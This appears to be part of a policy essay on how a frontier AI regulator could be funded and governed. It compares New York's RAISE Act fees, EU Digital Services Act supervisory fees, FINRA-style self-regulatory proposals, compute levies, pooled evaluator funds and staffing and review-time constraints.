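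Under the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Commission already charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. A company's share depends largely on how many users it has, and no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year. Meta and TikTok sued over how the Commission had calculated their fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that charged them, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, while the law required a more general kind of rule. The court left the duty to pay intact and gave the Commission up to 12 months to correct the procedure.

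New York's courts would apply different law, but the case shows how a fee with an undefined formula can be challenged. A developer can dispute how the state worked out the shares without having to argue that the fee itself is unfair. DIGIT would be safer if it adopted a formula by regulation before sending large bills.

The European ceiling would also suit AI developers badly because it is based on profit. A platform that makes no profit owes nothing, however many people use it. An AI developer can have very high revenue and still report a loss because it spends so much on computing, so the ceiling could exempt some of the companies that most need supervision. New York's $500 million threshold avoids this problem because it is based on revenue.

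### A regulator that belongs to its members

Much of the federal discussion in 2026 has been about a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject or change its rules.

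*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how quickly the idea moved. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has studied AI governance, proposed such a body in April. Google published its own version in June and called it a "FARO." In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision and said it should be operating before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. At the end of July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

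Google's version starts with a voluntary stage. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release so that the body could test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part in order to sell in the United States. The companies paying for the body would have the most power over it during the voluntary stage, because a company that disliked a test result could stop both paying and submitting models. The body would also be establishing its working practices during this stage.

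A self-regulatory organization doesn't need an appropriation to spend its members' money. It could hire in October even if Congress didn't finish the budget until January, and a senator could not threaten it with cuts as one threatened the NRC in 1998. But AI developers would formally share in governing it through year-round seats on the board that approves the rules, whereas drug makers bargain with the FDA only every five years.

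Thomas sees the composition of that board as perhaps the most important choice and proposes several protections against capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. Developers would elect the industry governors together, which would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. If the government supervisor asked for a rule and got an inadequate response, it could impose its own.

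That last protection is probably the most valuable, because it removes the benefit of stalling. It works only if the supervisor has enough experts to write a good rule itself, so the government would still have to pay for some of the scarce specialists the organization is meant to supply.

The rule for appointing new independent governors also weakens the independent majority. A candidate would need the support of most of the industry governors as well as most of the sitting independent ones. Thomas argues that the industry has to respect the people who judge it. But the rule lets the companies veto anyone they expect to be strict, and over time the independent seats could go to people the developers find unobjectionable. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues worry that the outside interests of FINRA's public governors may shift and gradually move the board away from the public's priorities.

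Thomas also expects competition to encourage enforcement, because some developer will always gain when the organization enforces a rule that costs its rivals more. This is plausible for rules that affect companies differently. But competition does not protect against a standard that is too lenient on every member, because they might all prefer it.

The main argument for accepting these risks is that the president would have less influence over a private board that only its own members can remove. Thomas writes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so an AI regulator inside the government would be exposed to whichever party is in power. This is a serious point, since in 2025 the president dismissed an NRC commissioner and ordered the agency to set deadlines. But a private board would not be fully insulated, because the supervising agency would still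 approve the organization's rules and budget.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a federal agency instead. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would also make the government the regulator. An agency could charge developers fees too, and Congress would then have to decide whether those fees expire. If they did, five companies would have the same leverage over the AI regulator that drug makers have over the FDA, and far fewer companies would need to agree. A permanent duty to charge fees, like the NRC's, would prevent them from gaining that leverage but would lead to more lobbying over the agency's annual appropriation.

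Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an agency industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures, but argues that it has never given any agency all three. Congress has given agencies some of these, however. For example, banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which was still strict enough that Countrywide left for another regulator.

### Keeping the money away from the judgment

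Thomas would put the charge on the companies that supply computing power rather than on AI developers. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. Congress would set the minimum and maximum charge as percentages of spending on computing. The organization would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers spend $300 billion a year on computing and that Congress sets the limits at 0.01 and 0.05 percent. The budget would have to fall between

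0.0001 × $300 billion = $30 million and 0.0005 × $300 billion = $150 million.

If spending on computing doubled, both limits would double without a new vote in Congress, so the regulator could grow with the industry. The minimum would also stop a hostile supervisor from severely underfunding the regulator.

This levy would still apply if a developer switched suppliers, and the regulator would lose no revenue if the developer closed and others bought its computing time. The levy would also cover foreign models run on American computers, which a fee on domestic developers might not.

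It is less certain that the levy would separate the companies that pay from the companies that are regulated. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell computing and train frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft also invest in other developers. Some of the largest payments would therefore come from companies with a direct interest in lenient rules. The statute would also have to cover developers that build their own data centers, or they could avoid the levy by not renting computing.

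Many of the customers who ultimately paid would have nothing to do with frontier AI. A hospital that rents computers to store its records, for example, would contribute to the cost of testing whether models could help someone develop biological weapons. The amounts would be tiny, but the House of Representatives might treat the charge as a tax because these customers have so little connection to the service, and a tax would be harder to get through Congress.

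Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, focus less on which companies contribute than on what their money can fund. They would divide the work into three parts. One group would use only money from outside the industry to write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organization RAND and the civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, would carry out the evaluations.

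They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer could take its business to a more generous rating agency, so the comparison fits a developer that hires its own auditor better than a regulator funded by a compulsory fee.

Their rule is still sensible for the standards themselves, because a weak standard affects every later test and can stay in place for years. The National Academies committee took a similar view of drugs when it preferred taxes as the way to fund safety monitoring. But the three authors don't say who would supply the neutral money. If Congress did, the standards would depend on annual appropriations. Foundations could also pay, but several large donors have ties to AI companies or firm views about AI risk.

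Even without industry funding, the people writing the standards will need to consult AI companies, which know more than anyone else about how their models work. In the drug fee talks, companies had an advantage because of their place in the negotiations as well as their payments. A group funded entirely by taxpayers could give developers the same advantage if it met them in private and heard from everyone else at public meetings. Industry-funded testing tools could also shape the results, since evaluations are unlikely to reveal dangers that the tools can't measure.

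In a third design, the industry would still pay the evaluators, but companies would not choose them. Each developer would pay into a common fund according to a formula. A public body would assign an evaluator to each model and pay the same amount whatever the evaluator found. Gujarat's reformed pollution audits worked roughly like this and used repeat measurements to catch false reports, although the researchers had raised the money for the fund themselves.

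A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A license alone would not keep the auditors honest, since Gujarat's auditors held state certificates throughout the years they were inventing readings. It would matter more whether a developer could choose among the licensed firms and replace one that had written a critical report.

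A pool for AI would have far fewer clients than Gujarat's. The Gujarat trial covered hundreds of plants, so an auditor who lost one client's goodwill had plenty of others. If four evaluation firms shared one audit a year for each of five developers, each firm would average 1.25 audits a year from the pool. At a hypothetical $2 million per audit, that is $2.5 million a year. A developer could outweigh that income with a single $5 million contract for other work. The pool would therefore need to bar evaluators from taking other business from the developers, and give them enough paid work to survive without it.

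Repeat tests would be easier to arrange for AI models than for drugs, because a second team can run the same test on the same model without enrolling new patients. But two honest teams may get different answers. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models and that results are often published without their uncertainty. In Gujarat, a chimney's emissions could be measured twice with the same accepted method, so the researchers could safely pay auditors more for matching the second reading. Paying AI evaluators the same way might reward them for choosing the most conventional test.

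### Access, experts and time

A reactor can't move to a different regulator's territory, and a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. AI developers are more mobile, since they can train a model in another state or country. But the RAISE Act also applies to models deployed or operating in New York, so a developer would have to give up its customers there to avoid the law. Few large companies would do that to avoid a fee of a few million dollars. They might do it, or threaten to, if the state demanded changes that delayed a major release.

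Developers have more leverage through their control over access to the models than through the fees they pay. If a company stops paying, New York can divide its share among the others, but nobody else can supply its model if it stops cooperating with testers. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds data, and NRC inspectors can examine a reactor in person. AI companies, according to Nguyen and colleagues, decide for themselves whether to let outsiders test their models, and they allow it under nondisclosure agreements and one release at a time.

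The RAISE Act does little to change this. Developers have to summarize their own risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but the Act gives DIGIT no power to test a model itself. With a bigger budget, the office could read the summaries more closely but still could not check them against the model. Nguyen and colleagues propose that any agreement combine several years of funding with access to models, including ones the company uses only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

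Even with access, the regulator would need people able to use it. Thomas takes about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. At the NRC, the pay and benefits of a front-line employee come to

$154 per hour × 1,481 hours = about $228,000 a year.

If the illustrative $20 million office spent its whole budget on staff, it could employ 88 people at the NRC's rate or 20 at Thomas's. The best argument for charging the industry is that a legislature may balk at using taxes to pay a public employee a million dollars, while the developers can easily afford it. But fees alone won't allow such salaries if the law still holds pay to the ordinary civil service scale. Thomas thinks Congress would be more willing to allow them in a private organization.

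Thomas would also let member companies lend staff to the committees that draft technical rules. This would keep the committees up to date, but these staff would be writing rules for employers they expected to return to. Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to lend technical talent, but for building shared testing tools. They recommend stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a step toward a job at an AI company.

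Speed may be the biggest practical difference between reviewing AI models and reviewing drugs or reactors. The FDA and the NRC usually take many months to complete a major review, whereas Google's plan would allow at most 30 days to test a model before release. Suppose 20 engineers had to review 20 models a year, for the full 30 days each. If the releases were spread evenly, one or two reviews would be under way at any time, with about 12 engineers on each on average. If all five developers released a model in the same month, perhaps to keep up with one another, each review would have four engineers.

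The evidence on drug deadlines suggests that such a crush would lead to hurried decisions, no matter who paid the engineers. The regulator could keep spare staff for busy months, though the developers paying the fees would probably see that as waste. Or it could be allowed to extend reviews, as the FDA would be under its proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032.

Because models change so quickly, Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying less on a single test before release and more on certifying a developer's processes and monitoring its systems continuously. A yearly assessment like New York's suits this work better than a fee for each model. The office's income would not jump when companies released several models at once or fall when they paused, so it could keep the same staff between releases.
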